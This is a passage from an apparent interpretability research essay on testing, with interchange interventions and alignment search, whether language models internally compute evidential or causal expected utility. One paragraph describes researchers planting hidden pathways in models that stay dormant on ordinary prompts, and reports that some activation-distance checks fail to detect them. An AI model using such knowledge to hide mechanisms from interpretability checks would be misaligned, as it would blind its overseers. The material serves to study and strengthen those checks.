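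The researcher can make this harder by giving the predictor different accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers, such as 90% and 60%. The evidential choice then depends on both numbers, so a network that uses only one of them gives wrong answers even before any swap. The researcher might still find *p*₁ with a linear map in a layer that no longer uses it, but the network would at least have combined information about both probabilities.

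### Activations outside the normal range

Swapping the coordinate from a question with accuracy 0.99 into one with accuracy 0.5 also raises the small network's unused accuracy activation to 1.09, a value no question produces. This is harmless because later layers ignore that activation. In a larger network, an unusual value could activate a part that doesn't affect the output on ordinary inputs.

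Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that swaps easily create activations outside a network's natural range. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the point (1, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that this eventually happens with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also measured shifts away from natural activations in language models under several common methods, including a version of DAS. To reduce these shifts, they propose adding a penalty when training the map.

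Tests of decision calculations can create unnatural states even when the map is right. If the predictor is always equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, *p*₁ and *p*₂ always add up to 1. Replacing *p*₁ alone then produces a pair of probabilities that the network never represents when it answers the test questions without an intervention. Including questions with unequal accuracies also solves this problem, because such pairs then occur naturally.

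Some researchers check how far an intervention moves the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its interventions kept the length of the activation vector between 0.91 and 1.10 times the original, within the range of natural variation. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags activations that lie too far from the average, given how much they normally vary. These checks can detect severe disruption, but an intervention that moves the activations only slightly may still work through the wrong mechanism.

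Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such distance measures on four language models in which they had planted hidden pathways. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the models' behaviour didn't change. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which successful interventions depended on them. They scored each measure by how often it ranked a success through a hidden pathway as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On a task about gendered pronouns, distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the false successes were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. The kind of distance that *reward-lens* uses gave inconsistent results.

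Liu and Chen's own test instead limits every neuron in later layers to the values it takes in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears. The score was 0.82 or higher when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version helped in only some of these cases.

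DAS was especially likely to exploit the planted pathways. When the pathways pushed neurons outside their normal range, between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. These figures don't measure how common false successes are in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found signs of the problem in at most 0.8% of successes. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found signs in about 30% of successes on a verb-agreement task, but in that test they had barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the genuine variable.

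Both kinds of check may miss parasite features. Given a sentence about a man, the network could end up in a state that it normally reaches for plural subjects. Every later activation would then look normal, even though the network would never reach that state from this sentence on its own.

### Checks on a match

A researcher can remove the matched coordinates and see whether the network still does its task. When Sutter and colleagues did this with carry-one, Llama's accuracy on ordinary additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of directions left an average accuracy of 99.12%. Nearly half of random two-digit additions involve a carry, so removing the only copy of that information should have lowered accuracy much more. But language models can compensate for missing parts, so the result doesn't prove that Llama never uses these coordinates. Llama may also store a genuine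 carry variable elsewhere, perhaps non-linearly.

Removing the matched coordinate can also make a false match look genuine. In the small predictor network, removing it raises the accuracy needed for the network to take one box from 0.5005 to 0.854. This happens because the coordinate overlaps with the score, which the network does use.

For that network, Makelov and colleagues' check is more informative. It drops the unused accuracy activation, so the researcher can copy only the score. With a base accuracy of 0.99 and a source accuracy of 0.5, the network then takes both boxes, while the evidential model still predicts one. In a real language model, it is hard to decide what counts as unused. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8 that was unused by all later parts, so they considered only the three attention heads most important for the task.

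Another check is to map how the output changes across the intervention space. Sutter and colleagues did this by moving prompts to many points in the plane of their two coordinates and recording the output. In the gender task, prompts about men and women were separated along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. All the original prompts lay in a central region where the output stayed the same. Carry-one produced the same pattern. For genuine agreement between subject and verb, singular and plural prompts lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. Such a map would not expose the false *p*₁, because questions about accurate predictors already lie in the region where the small network takes one box.

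Transfer to new wordings is weaker evidence here than it was for untrained networks under non-linear maps. Makelov and colleagues' direction worked with new names and sentence templates. In another experiment by Sutter and colleagues, a map that made the topic of a review control its sentiment worked with nouns and adjectives absent from training. A discriminative direction can represent a topic, or a predictor's accuracy, across all wordings and still have no natural connection to the output. Transfer from questions about predictors to questions about twins would be a harder test, although a general representation of reliability might carry over even there.

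The researcher can also test an algorithm that shouldn't match the network. Sutter and colleagues trained maps to make the carry variable change Llama's answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Each of these wrong rules reached at least 96.6% accuracy, so the success of the correct rule is poor evidence that Llama implements it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends a related control of copying unrelated activations and checking that this doesn't produce the behaviour.

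For a decision calculation, the control could be a rule that takes one box whenever the opaque box is red. The researcher would give it the same maps and as many training examples as the evidential model, and vary the colour independently of the payoffs and accuracies. If box colour can determine the choice as effectively as the supposed *p*₁ does, the match with *p*₁ is weak evidence of how the network decides. If the control fails, the match is more credible, but the failure may also be because colour is harder to separate in that layer than accuracy.

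## Approximate matches and where they fail

An imperfect match can still be genuine. In the hierarchical equality experiment, the best rotations matched the network's first layer to the circuit on 88% to 100% of swaps, depending on the setup. Under the exact definition, an algorithm does not abstract a network under a given alignment map if even one swap fails. Many trained networks would fail this standard for every interesting algorithm, so researchers need to say how far a network is from an algorithm and how much distance is compatible with their claim.

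### Measuring the distance

In an exact abstraction, translating the result of a low-level intervention gives the same state as running the translated intervention on the high-level model. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, allow the two states to be up to α apart:

distance(τ(state of *L* after *i*), state of *H* after ω(*i*)) ≤ α

for every permitted intervention and every input. If α is zero, the abstraction is exact.

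The researcher has to choose how to measure the distance between two states. For a decision calculation, she could compare the probabilities, the expected utilities in dollars, or only the final choices. Beckers and colleagues leave this choice open because it depends on what the model is for, and a researcher who doesn't care about some variable can give it a weight of zero. She also has to state α, because in a finite model some α is always large enough for a match to count as approximate.

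This definition depends entirely on the worst case. For probabilistic models, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern also offer more lenient versions. One averages the distance over inputs but still uses the worst intervention. Another measures how often the distance reaches some threshold, which suits a researcher who worries only about serious errors. A third also averages over the different ways of carrying out the same high-level intervention. For example, someone could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan is very unlikely to do this, so that case should get little weight. Similarly, a source question could supply a probability of 0.7 as "70%" or "seven times in ten", and an average would weight each wording by how often it occurs.

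Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues classify interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as a special case of approximate abstraction. IIA averages over a chosen distribution of interventions instead of taking the worst case, and it compares only outputs. For a decision calculation, it therefore checks the final choice but not the quantities that led to it.

### A 95% score for the wrong theory

Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs of base and source questions, but only 50 are distinguishing pairs, on which the evidential and causal models predict different choices after the swap. This could easily happen if most questions resemble the exam example, where both theories use the same probabilities. A network that always conditions correctly, as the evidential model does, still agrees with the causal model on the other 950 pairs, so the causal model has an IIA of 95%.

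A network that really is causal, but gives the wrong answer on a random 5% of swaps, would have the same score. If each question has two options, the expected scores are:

| Network | Causal model, all pairs | Evidential model, all pairs | Causal model, distinguishing pairs | Evidential model, distinguishing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions perfectly | 95% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Causal, with random errors | 95% | 90.5% | 95% | 5% |

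The score on distinguishing pairs separates the two networks, but using the worst-case distance instead of the average does not. If the distance is 1 whenever the choices differ, both networks are at the maximum distance from the causal model, because each disagrees with it at least once.

The 95% also depends on the mix of pairs the researcher chose. If half of the pairs were distinguishing, the causal model would score 50% on the network that conditions, even though the network hadn't changed. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) therefore treats a score as a claim only about a stated distribution of inputs and interventions.

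### Small errors near the switching point

With the standard payoffs, an evidential decision theorist switches from taking both boxes to taking one when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005. Suppose a network conditions correctly but uses an accuracy 0.01 lower than the stated one. At a stated accuracy of 0.99, it calculates an expected utility of 980,000 for one box instead of 990,000, and 21,000 for both boxes instead of 11,000. Its expected utilities are wrong by 10,000 at every accuracy, but its choice is wrong only between 0.5005 and 0.5105.

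| Stated accuracies in the test | Wrong choices |
|---|---|
| Only 0.5 and 0.99 | 0% |
| Spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 | 2% |
| Spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.52 | 50% |

A theorem in *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) connects errors in values to errors in choices. It concerns compressed versions of a network, but the reasoning applies to any system that scores its options and picks the highest. If no score is wrong by more than ε, the choice can change only where the best option leads by 2ε or less. So, over any set of swaps,

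P(choices differ) ≤ P(lead ≤ 2ε) + P(some score is wrong by more than ε).

In the example, ε is 10,000. The evidential theorist's preferred option leads by 20,000 or less only when the accuracy is between 0.4905 and 0.5105, so mistakes can occur only in that range. They all fall in its upper half because the network's estimate of the accuracy is always too low.

Pairs near the switching point strictly test whether a network combines probabilities as the formula requires, but they also make small errors look large. By the evidential theorist's reckoning, a wrong choice in this range costs at most $20,000. Plotting the agreement between network and model against the size of the lead in expected value would help, because an evidential network with small errors fails only where the lead is small. At an accuracy of 0.99, one-boxing leads by $979,000, so a network that takes both boxes there is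 making a large error.

A network can also make the right choice while computing badly wrong expected values. If it treats a predictor's accuracy of 0.99 as 0.7, it values taking one box at $700,000 and taking both at $301,000, so it still takes one box. Adding a sure $800,000 as a third option exposes the error, because the network would take it and an evidential decision theorist wouldn't.

### Errors that add up

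An alignment map can work for each variable separately and fail when the experimenter swaps several at once. Suppose a network conditions perfectly, but the learned rotation captures only 90% of each probability. After a swap, the network uses 90% of the source's value plus 10% of the base's. The table shows the results for a base accuracy of 0.4 and a source accuracy of 0.51.

| Taken from the source | Evidential model: one box, both boxes | Evidential choice | Network: one box, both boxes | Network's choice |
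|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*₁ | 510,000, 601,000 | Both boxes | 499,000, 601,000 | Both boxes |
| *p*₂ | 400,000, 491,000 | Both boxes | 400,000, 502,000 | Both boxes |
| *p*₁ and *p*₂ | 510,000, 491,000 | One box | 499,000, 502,000 | Both boxes |

Each swapped probability shifts one expected utility by 11,000. This error doesn't change which option is preferred after a single swap, because that option leads by 91,000. After the double swap, the lead is only 19,000, and the two errors together reverse it.

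Beckers and colleagues define their distance over interventions on any number of variables, whereas an earlier measure, the structural intervention distance, counts only the effects of intervening on one variable at a time. They object that variables sometimes act together, so that two models differ only when someone intervenes on more than one.

Interpreting a test's score therefore requires knowing how often the test swaps several variables at once. In an example from Asiaee, the experimenter swaps each variable with a fixed probability, and a probability of 0.1 tests a much weaker claim than 0.5. For the two probabilities in the evidential model, a swap probability of 0.1 would swap both in 1% of trials, and 0.5 would swap both in 25%. At 0.1, the test would rarely expose a map with the flaw shown in the table.

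### Different algorithms for different inputs

Failures can also be concentrated in certain inputs. If 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm could be a mostly correct account of the network or a completely misleading one. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) raise this problem in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* and address it by assigning different inputs to different algorithms.

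In one experiment, GPT-2 small was trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and learned to do so perfectly. Some of the candidate algorithms add two of the numbers first, and others keep one number separate until the end. A trivial algorithm that goes straight from the three numbers to the total matches every layer perfectly but explains nothing. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found the separate numbers in the first four layers and only the total in layer 11. In the layers between, no informative algorithm fitted perfectly. Adding the first two numbers first did better than starting with another pair, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and cannot use the third number while processing the second.

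A combined model contains the variables of several algorithms, and each input activates only one algorithm's variables. For example, the model could start by adding the first two numbers when the first number is 3 or less, start by adding the last two when it is between 4 and 6, and compute the total in one step when it is higher.

To find the groups, a program swaps between every two inputs in both directions and records how many of the two swaps succeed for each algorithm. For each algorithm, it then builds a group, starting with the inputs that match the most others and adding inputs as long as the group's average IIA meets a minimum set by the researcher. The program assigns the largest group to its algorithm and repeats the process on the remaining inputs. It assigns any inputs left at the end to the trivial algorithm.

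Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of a hypothesis as the share of inputs it assigns to an informative algorithm. Assigning every input to the trivial algorithm gives perfect accuracy but zero strength. Using one informative algorithm for every input raises strength to its maximum but usually causes more failures.

On another task, with 64 logical formulas such as "not (*X* and not *Y*)", when the minimum IIA was 100%, single algorithms covered at most about half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. With a minimum of 80%, each single algorithm covered every input, so combining them had no advantage. Similarly, on the addition task, combinations covered more inputs than single algorithms only when the required accuracy was high.

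The program chooses the groups using the same swaps that it scores, so high coverage doesn't show that the groups would hold for new inputs. It also scores only swaps within a group, so if two groups each contain half of the inputs, it leaves half of all possible pairs unscored.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, check whether such groups extend to new inputs by training a classifier to predict which group an input belongs to. They gave the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct lists of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. They hypothesized that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs matched in both directions, and the well-explained group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. Sorting new questions by this rule gave an IIA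 of 90% within the group, and sorting them with a classifier that used the model's internal features gave 98%.

The groups can also reveal a variable that the algorithm lacks. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "(*A* and *B*) or *C*", with *A*, *B* and *C* each true half the time. In one layer, DAS found coordinates that matched the final answer with an IIA of about 0.78. In the well-explained group, "*A* and *B*" was false, so the answer was *C*. This suggests that the coordinates held only *C*. Such coordinates should match on about 81% of random pairs, because they fail only when *C* is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "*A* and *B*". The observed score is close to that, so it fits a good match to *C* better than a noisy match to the full answer.

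High agreement within a group is weak evidence if no swap within that group should change the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same researchers tested a subspace that was supposed to represent the language spoken in a city. Its IIA was 14.3% overall, but about 98% within groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the subspace between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so the 98% mainly shows that the swap didn't disrupt the model's answer.

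### A network with a memorised rule

Suppose a network calculates conditional expected utilities in stories about predictors, but takes both boxes whenever a story mentions a gene, because it has memorised that answer. It makes the same choices as a functional decision theorist on the textbook problems. If 60% of the questions are about predictors, 36% of random pairs contain two such questions, and the evidential model matches the network on all of them. If the model matches half of the other pairs by chance, its IIA is 68%.

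A combined model describes this network much better. It assigns the predictor questions to the evidential algorithm and the gene questions to the trivial one, which gives an IIA of 100% within each group and a strength of 60%. But the program could also assign some gene questions to the evidential algorithm. If the accuracy is 0.5 or lower in two of them, both the evidential model and the memorised rule predict "both boxes" after any swap of *p*₁ or *p*₂ between them. The researcher should therefore require each group to contain swaps that change the predicted choice.

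The functional model is a serious rival here because it covers both kinds of story with one algorithm. Adding the option of a sure $600,000 to the gene questions distinguishes it from the memorised rule. If the share of people with the gene, and so with a full box, rises from 50% to 70%, the functional theorist switches from taking the sure sum to taking both boxes. Swapping the corresponding probability in a functional network should cause the same switch, but it wouldn't affect the memorised rule.

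Li and colleagues first discard the inputs that a network gets wrong, so that they don't mistake a failure at the task for a failure of the interpretation. This step is risky for decision problems, which have no agreed right answers. If a researcher took the evidential theorist's choices as correct, she would discard the gene questions on which the theories disagree, and the evidential model might then match everything that remained.

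### Simple algorithms and their errors

A researcher can always improve the fit by adding exceptions to the algorithm. Sun and Toneva point out that every network is trivially an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. A description that people can use has to be somewhat inaccurate, but this doesn't establish when a simple algorithm that fits imperfectly explains a network better than a complicated one that fits exactly.

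Geiger, Harding and Icard connect approximate matches to misrepresentation. On the account they use, part of a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part could get the property wrong. They imagine a network that almost implements the equality circuit. For one pair of different objects, it enters the state it normally enters for equal objects and then gives the wrong answer. It is natural to say the network misrepresents the pair as equal.

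However, the same circuit with one added exception, which treats that pair as equal, fits this network exactly. Strictly speaking, the network implements this algorithm and not the simple circuit. Under the exact algorithm, the internal state is correct, so nothing is misrepresented. Anyone who calls the state an error has already chosen the simpler algorithm over the more accurate one.

They suggest two reasons that could justify preferring the simple algorithm. The wrong answer may be a mistake that a larger system tends to correct, which would make the simple algorithm an ideal that the network moves towards. Simple algorithms may also predict behaviour on new inputs better, since there is evidence that people and neural networks learn in ways that favour compact descriptions.

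A researcher can test where in a decision calculation the supposed error occurs. Suppose a network conditions correctly except when the question gives the predictor's accuracy as "two chances in three", which it treats as 0.5. It then takes both boxes, while the evidential theorist takes one. The researcher can copy *p*₁ and *p*₂ into this run from a question that says "66.7%". If the network now takes one box, its later calculation works and the fault lies in its starting probabilities, which supports describing it as an evidential calculation with a misread input. If it still takes both boxes, the supposed error probably affects a later step.

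Without such a test, someone could excuse any failure by calling the algorithm an idealisation. For example, they could describe the network that conditions perfectly as a causal theorist that makes mistakes on 5% of pairs. Beckers and colleagues prove that if the map groups variables as constructive abstraction requires, an algorithm that approximately abstracts one system exactly abstracts some other system with the same low-level variables but different functions relating them. The theorem doesn't require the two systems to be similar in any other way, so someone can always call a network a flawed version of a causal theorist, however large the flaws are.

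Here the evidential model predicts exactly the choices that were supposed to be mistakes, and it is about as simple as the causal model. Simplicity can be a reason to prefer an imperfect algorithm over a long list of exceptions, but not over an equally simple algorithm that fits better.

### Which scores to publish

A single IIA score cannot reveal any of these failures, so a published test of a decision calculation should report scores for each variable swapped alone and for combinations of variables, since errors that are harmless separately can add up. It should also report separate scores for predictor, gene, lottery and exam questions, including swaps from one kind to another. Readers would see the memorised rule in these separate scores, but not in an overall score of 68%.

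The score on distinguishing pairs matters most for choosing between theories. Researchers should report it for every candidate algorithm, using the same class of alignment maps and the same number of training examples for each. High scores can still be spurious, but readers could see whether the evidential model beats its rivals on pairs where their predictions differ.

Distinguishing pairs may be rare, which makes their score uncertain. Asiaee gives a simple rule for the number of random tests that guarantees a margin of error ε with confidence 1 − δ:

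*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence, this requires 738 tests. If only 5% of pairs are distinguishing, a researcher who samples at random needs about 14,760 pairs to get 738 distinguishing ones.

She can instead sample distinguishing pairs more often and weight the average to correct for this. If these pairs make up half of her test but 5% of the population she wants to describe, each should get a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and every other pair 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. For the network that conditions perfectly, the causal model's weighted score is again 95%, and she has far more evidence that its score on distinguishing pairs is zero.

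The rule for *n* assumes that the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. If she checks the score every few hundred swaps and stops when it looks good, she can overstate the match. Asiaee offers wider intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. In experiments on image classifiers and GPT-2 small, these intervals showed that some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support. A small gap between the evidential and causal models could also lack support, so the researcher should report the uncertainty in that gap as well as in each score.

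## Tests on trained networks and language models

In the full test, a researcher would align a trained network with the calculations of rival decision theories and compare how well each one matches. Nobody seems to have published this test yet, though the literature is growing fast enough that such a study may exist. Researchers have already trained networks to contain a chosen algorithm, compared rival algorithms inside one language model, and changed a model's choices in games and gambles by intervening on its activations.

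### Networks built around a known algorithm

A researcher who finds a match in a language model can't easily check it, because she doesn't know how the model decides. She could first test her method on a network whose algorithm she knows. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to build such a network, called interchange intervention training. It fixes the alignment in advance and adjusts the network's weights, whereas distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts the alignment map and leaves the weights alone.

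For each pair of inputs, a base and a source, a program runs the network on the source, copies the chosen activations into the run on the base, and compares the resulting output with the algorithm's output after the matching swap. Gradient descent then changes the weights to reduce the difference. Because the same weights produced the copied activations, gradient descent also updates them through the source run.

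A second toy network for logical "and" shows what this changes. For inputs *p* and *q*, its activations are

*h*₁ = 0.45*p* + 0.05*q* and *h*₂ = 0.05*p* + 0.5*q*.

It outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1 is above zero, which is correct for all four inputs. But if the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and the experimenter copies *h*₁ from the source run into the base run, the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, so the network outputs "false" where the algorithm outputs "true". Counting swaps of either activation, the network and the algorithm agree on 26 of 32, an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 81.25%. After one training update, the sum in this example is about 0.13, all 32 swaps match, and the network's outputs without swaps are unchanged.

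Geiger and colleagues prove that if the training loss reaches zero on every pair, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment. The converse doesn't hold, because the loss also penalises right answers given with too little confidence. The toy network matches the algorithm perfectly while its loss is still above zero.

### A proposed control for decision calculations

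The same training could produce one network that calculates conditional expected utility and another that calculates interventional expected utility. The design below is a proposal, and there are no results for it.

Each question would report how 100 earlier participants in Newcomb's problem fared and offer a sure sum as a third option. The conditional network should learn to use *p*₁, the share of one-boxers whose opaque box was full, and *p*₂, the share of two-boxers whose opaque box was full. The causal network should learn to use *q*, the share of all participants whose opaque box was full, assuming that the network resembles a randomly chosen participant. The experimenter would train both networks only on questions where the two calculations lead to the same choice. The networks' answers would then be identical, and only the interchange training would make their internal computations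 differ.

Suppose that in the base question 25 of 50 one-boxers and 25 of 50 two-boxers had a full box, and the sure sum is $600,000. In the source question the numbers are 45 of 50 and 15 of 50, and the sure sum is $950,000. Both networks take the sure sum on both questions. A swap into the base separates them:

| Copied from the source | One box | Both boxes | Sure sum | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
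| *p*₁ = 0.9 | 900,000 | 501,000 | 600,000 | One box |
| *p*₂ = 0.3 | 500,000 | 301,000 | 600,000 | Sure sum |
| *q* = 0.6 | 600,000 | 601,000 | 600,000 | Both boxes |

Copying *p*₂ here has the same effect as copying the finished answer, so the training also needs sources in which two-boxers did well.

Once the networks are trained, the builder would add a fixed random rotation after the layer that holds these variables and undo it before the next layer. This leaves the network's behaviour unchanged but hides the variables from anyone who looks at single neurons. A second researcher, who doesn't know which network is which, would then run DAS with both candidate algorithms on each network. On distinguishing pairs, the conditional algorithm should score higher in one network and the causal algorithm in the other. She should also receive a network trained on the answers alone, and one that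 stores *p*₁ in activations that its later layers ignore. The network with the ignored activations would show how often her maps produce parasite features.

If the method fails on these networks, we have little reason to trust it on a language model. Success would be weaker evidence, because the builder trained these networks to respond cleanly to swaps. A network that learned to decide in some other way may store its probabilities much less cleanly. The builder also has to measure IIA at the planted location first, because training rarely reaches zero loss.

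### Rival algorithms for comparing prices

The closest precedent for comparing rival algorithms in a language model is *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that is small and dated by current standards. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55. The researchers wrote four algorithms that solve this task perfectly, so behaviour alone could not distinguish them. They searched seven layers for the algorithms' variables, using a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

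| Algorithm's intermediate variables | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | About 0.50 | 0.85 or higher |
| Is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper one? | About 0.50 | 0.85 or higher |
| Midpoint of the two limits | About 0.60 | About 0.72 |
| The two limits, stored as one interval | About 0.60 | About 0.72 |

Alpaca's accuracy on the task was 85%, which is roughly the maximum IIA possible. The first two algorithms reached that maximum, while the other two got about halfway to it from their baseline. The first two are compatible, since the first is the second with one variable dropped. The result therefore favours checking the price limits separately over using a midpoint or an interval. A test of decision theories would need to make the same comparison, with expected utilities in place of price limits.

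A newer experiment suggests that models may not represent expected utilities. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, a 2026 paper that also uses DAS, examines comparisons like 3 kilometres with 2,500 metres. It reports that the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units steered models' answers more strongly than the converted quantities did, whereas a person would naturally convert both to the same unit.

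Gambles could work the same way. Suppose that gamble A pays *u*₁ with probability *p*₁, gamble B pays *u*₂ with probability *p*₂, and each pays nothing otherwise. A has the higher expected value exactly when

log(*p*₁/*p*₂) + log(*u*₁/*u*₂) > 0.

A network could add up these two cues without multiplying a probability by a payoff. If it weighted them equally, it would always make the same choices as an expected-value calculator. If it gave payoffs one and a half times as much weight, it would prefer a 30% chance of $1,000,000 to an 80% chance of $500,000, although the second is worth $100,000 more on average. A test of decision theories should include cue-adding algorithms among the candidates, because a network that uses one could fail the tests for both the evidential and the causal model.

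### Predicting answers to new questions

Geiger, Harding and Icard cite *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that good matches have predictive value. Huang, Tao and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, including the price task. They used DAS to locate an algorithm's variables on familiar prompts, then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the currency or the language, and tried to predict which of the model's answers would be right.

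Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses the new question as the source and copies the located variable from it into several familiar questions that the model answered correctly. If the outputs match the algorithm's predictions, the method forecasts that the model's answer to the new question is right. The scores below are for the price task. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

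| Method | Familiar prompts | Different currency |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |
| Probe trained on the located variables | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Probe trained on the last word of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.793 | 0.631 |

The probes were better on familiar prompts but lost most of their advantage over guessing when the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings. One exception was an instruction-following task with longer prompts, where the model's confidence predicted its answers better.

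Variables with a higher IIA tended to predict better, but some representations in early layers had a high IIA and predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. Huang's team suggests choosing between locations with similar IIA by how well they predict.

A researcher would have to adapt this method for decision problems, because they have no agreed right answer to predict. She could use stories about predictors to locate *p*₁ and *p*₂, then use these variables to predict whether the model will choose as an evidential theorist would in each new story about twins. If the evidential variables predicted these choices better than the causal ones, that would support the evidential match in a way that a high IIA on the original stories can't.

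### Interventions on games and gambles

Several experiments have intervened on the choices themselves. In the most detailed, *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four language models play 50-round games. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone) is mutual defection. When asked for an action without any reasoning, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round, while Llama-3-8B defected almost every time.

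They examined Llama-3-8B with the logit lens, which applies a model's final readout step to its earlier layers. Defection had the higher probability in the early and middle layers. The probability of cooperating then rose to 0.95 in the second-to-last layer and fell to 0.39 at the output. In layer 22, at the last position of the prompt, they set the activations' component along one direction to fixed values from −30 to +30. The probability of cooperating rose at every step, from 0.000 to 0.925, and the model's text stayed fluent. An earlier version of the paper reported a weaker and less regular effect, which they now attribute to an unrepresentative sample of prompts.

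The models' behaviour suggests that this direction, despite having so much control, does not represent something like the difference in expected utility between cooperating and defecting. Their choices changed with the wording of the prompt, which shouldn't affect an expected-utility calculation if the payoffs stay the same. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square" without changing the structure of the game, average cooperation in the three larger models fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%, and the late surge in Llama-3-8B disappeared. Under its most deterministic setting, Llama-3-8B went from 2% cooperation to 100% when the prompt presented the same payoffs as a neutral task instead of a named dilemma.

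They conclude that a circuit triggered by words suppresses equilibrium play, and that the models don't lack competence. The claim about the circuit is well supported for Llama-3-8B, the only model they intervened on. The claim about competence is doubtful, because on 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels the models came close to an equilibrium in only 42%, 17%, 8% and 0% of cases. They also claim that the readout at the output ranks three models by how much they cooperate when they reason step by step. Their own results contradict this, since Llama-3-70B had the highest readout for cooperation, 0.82, but almost always defected when it reasoned step by step.

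The direction that controls the choice is also hard to find again. Repeating the extraction on three new sets of prompts gave directions that were similar to one another but almost perpendicular to the original, and fixing the component along the new direction barely changed the choice. Fixing the component along the original direction shows only that this direction can influence the choice. To find out what information it carries, a researcher could copy its component between games with different payoffs and check whether the choice changes at the point where an expected-utility calculation would change it.

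The same limitation affects work on attitudes to risk. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) estimated Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's preferences from 3,000 choices between gambles and found a direction in its activations that tracked them. Adding this direction made the model more willing to take gambles such as an 80% chance of $4,000 over a sure $3,000, and subtracting it made the model less willing. The direction could be raising the probability the model uses, raising the value it puts on the prize, or biasing the final choice towards the risky option, and each of these would need a different high-level model.

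Even a correctly decoded belief may not determine what a model does. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports broken links between models' observations, encoded beliefs and actions in games with hidden information.

One informal project, the interactive page *Activation Space Viewer*, looks directly for decision theories. It displays activations of the model Qwen3-32B for 350 scenarios, each with one answer in the style of evidential decision theory and one in the style of causal decision theory. The distance between the average activations for the two styles, measured at the last word of each answer, grows from 0.4 at the first layer to 145 at layer 63. An AI system wrote the code and commentary, and the page advises caution. Because the measurement compares texts that already contain the answer, the direction between the averages could reflect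 the wording of the two answers. The page describes no swap of activations that would show whether the model uses this direction when it chooses.

### Behaviour that an internal account would have to explain

Researchers could use future interchange tests to try to explain some specific behavioural results. In one experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning (strengthening whatever behaviour scores well) to train Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, on prisoner's dilemmas against another instance of itself that read the same prompt. Each player scored 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 points and the cooperator lost 1.

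The training scored each of Kimi's answers against its other answers to the same prompt. If nine in ten of those other answers cooperate, an answer that cooperates averages 0.8 points and one that defects averages 1.8, so the training reinforces defection. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory when asked which decision theory is correct. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory in all 100 answers.

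Kimi's answers also shifted on DTBench, a benchmark that Epoch AI describes as 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. On the attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 changed the other way.

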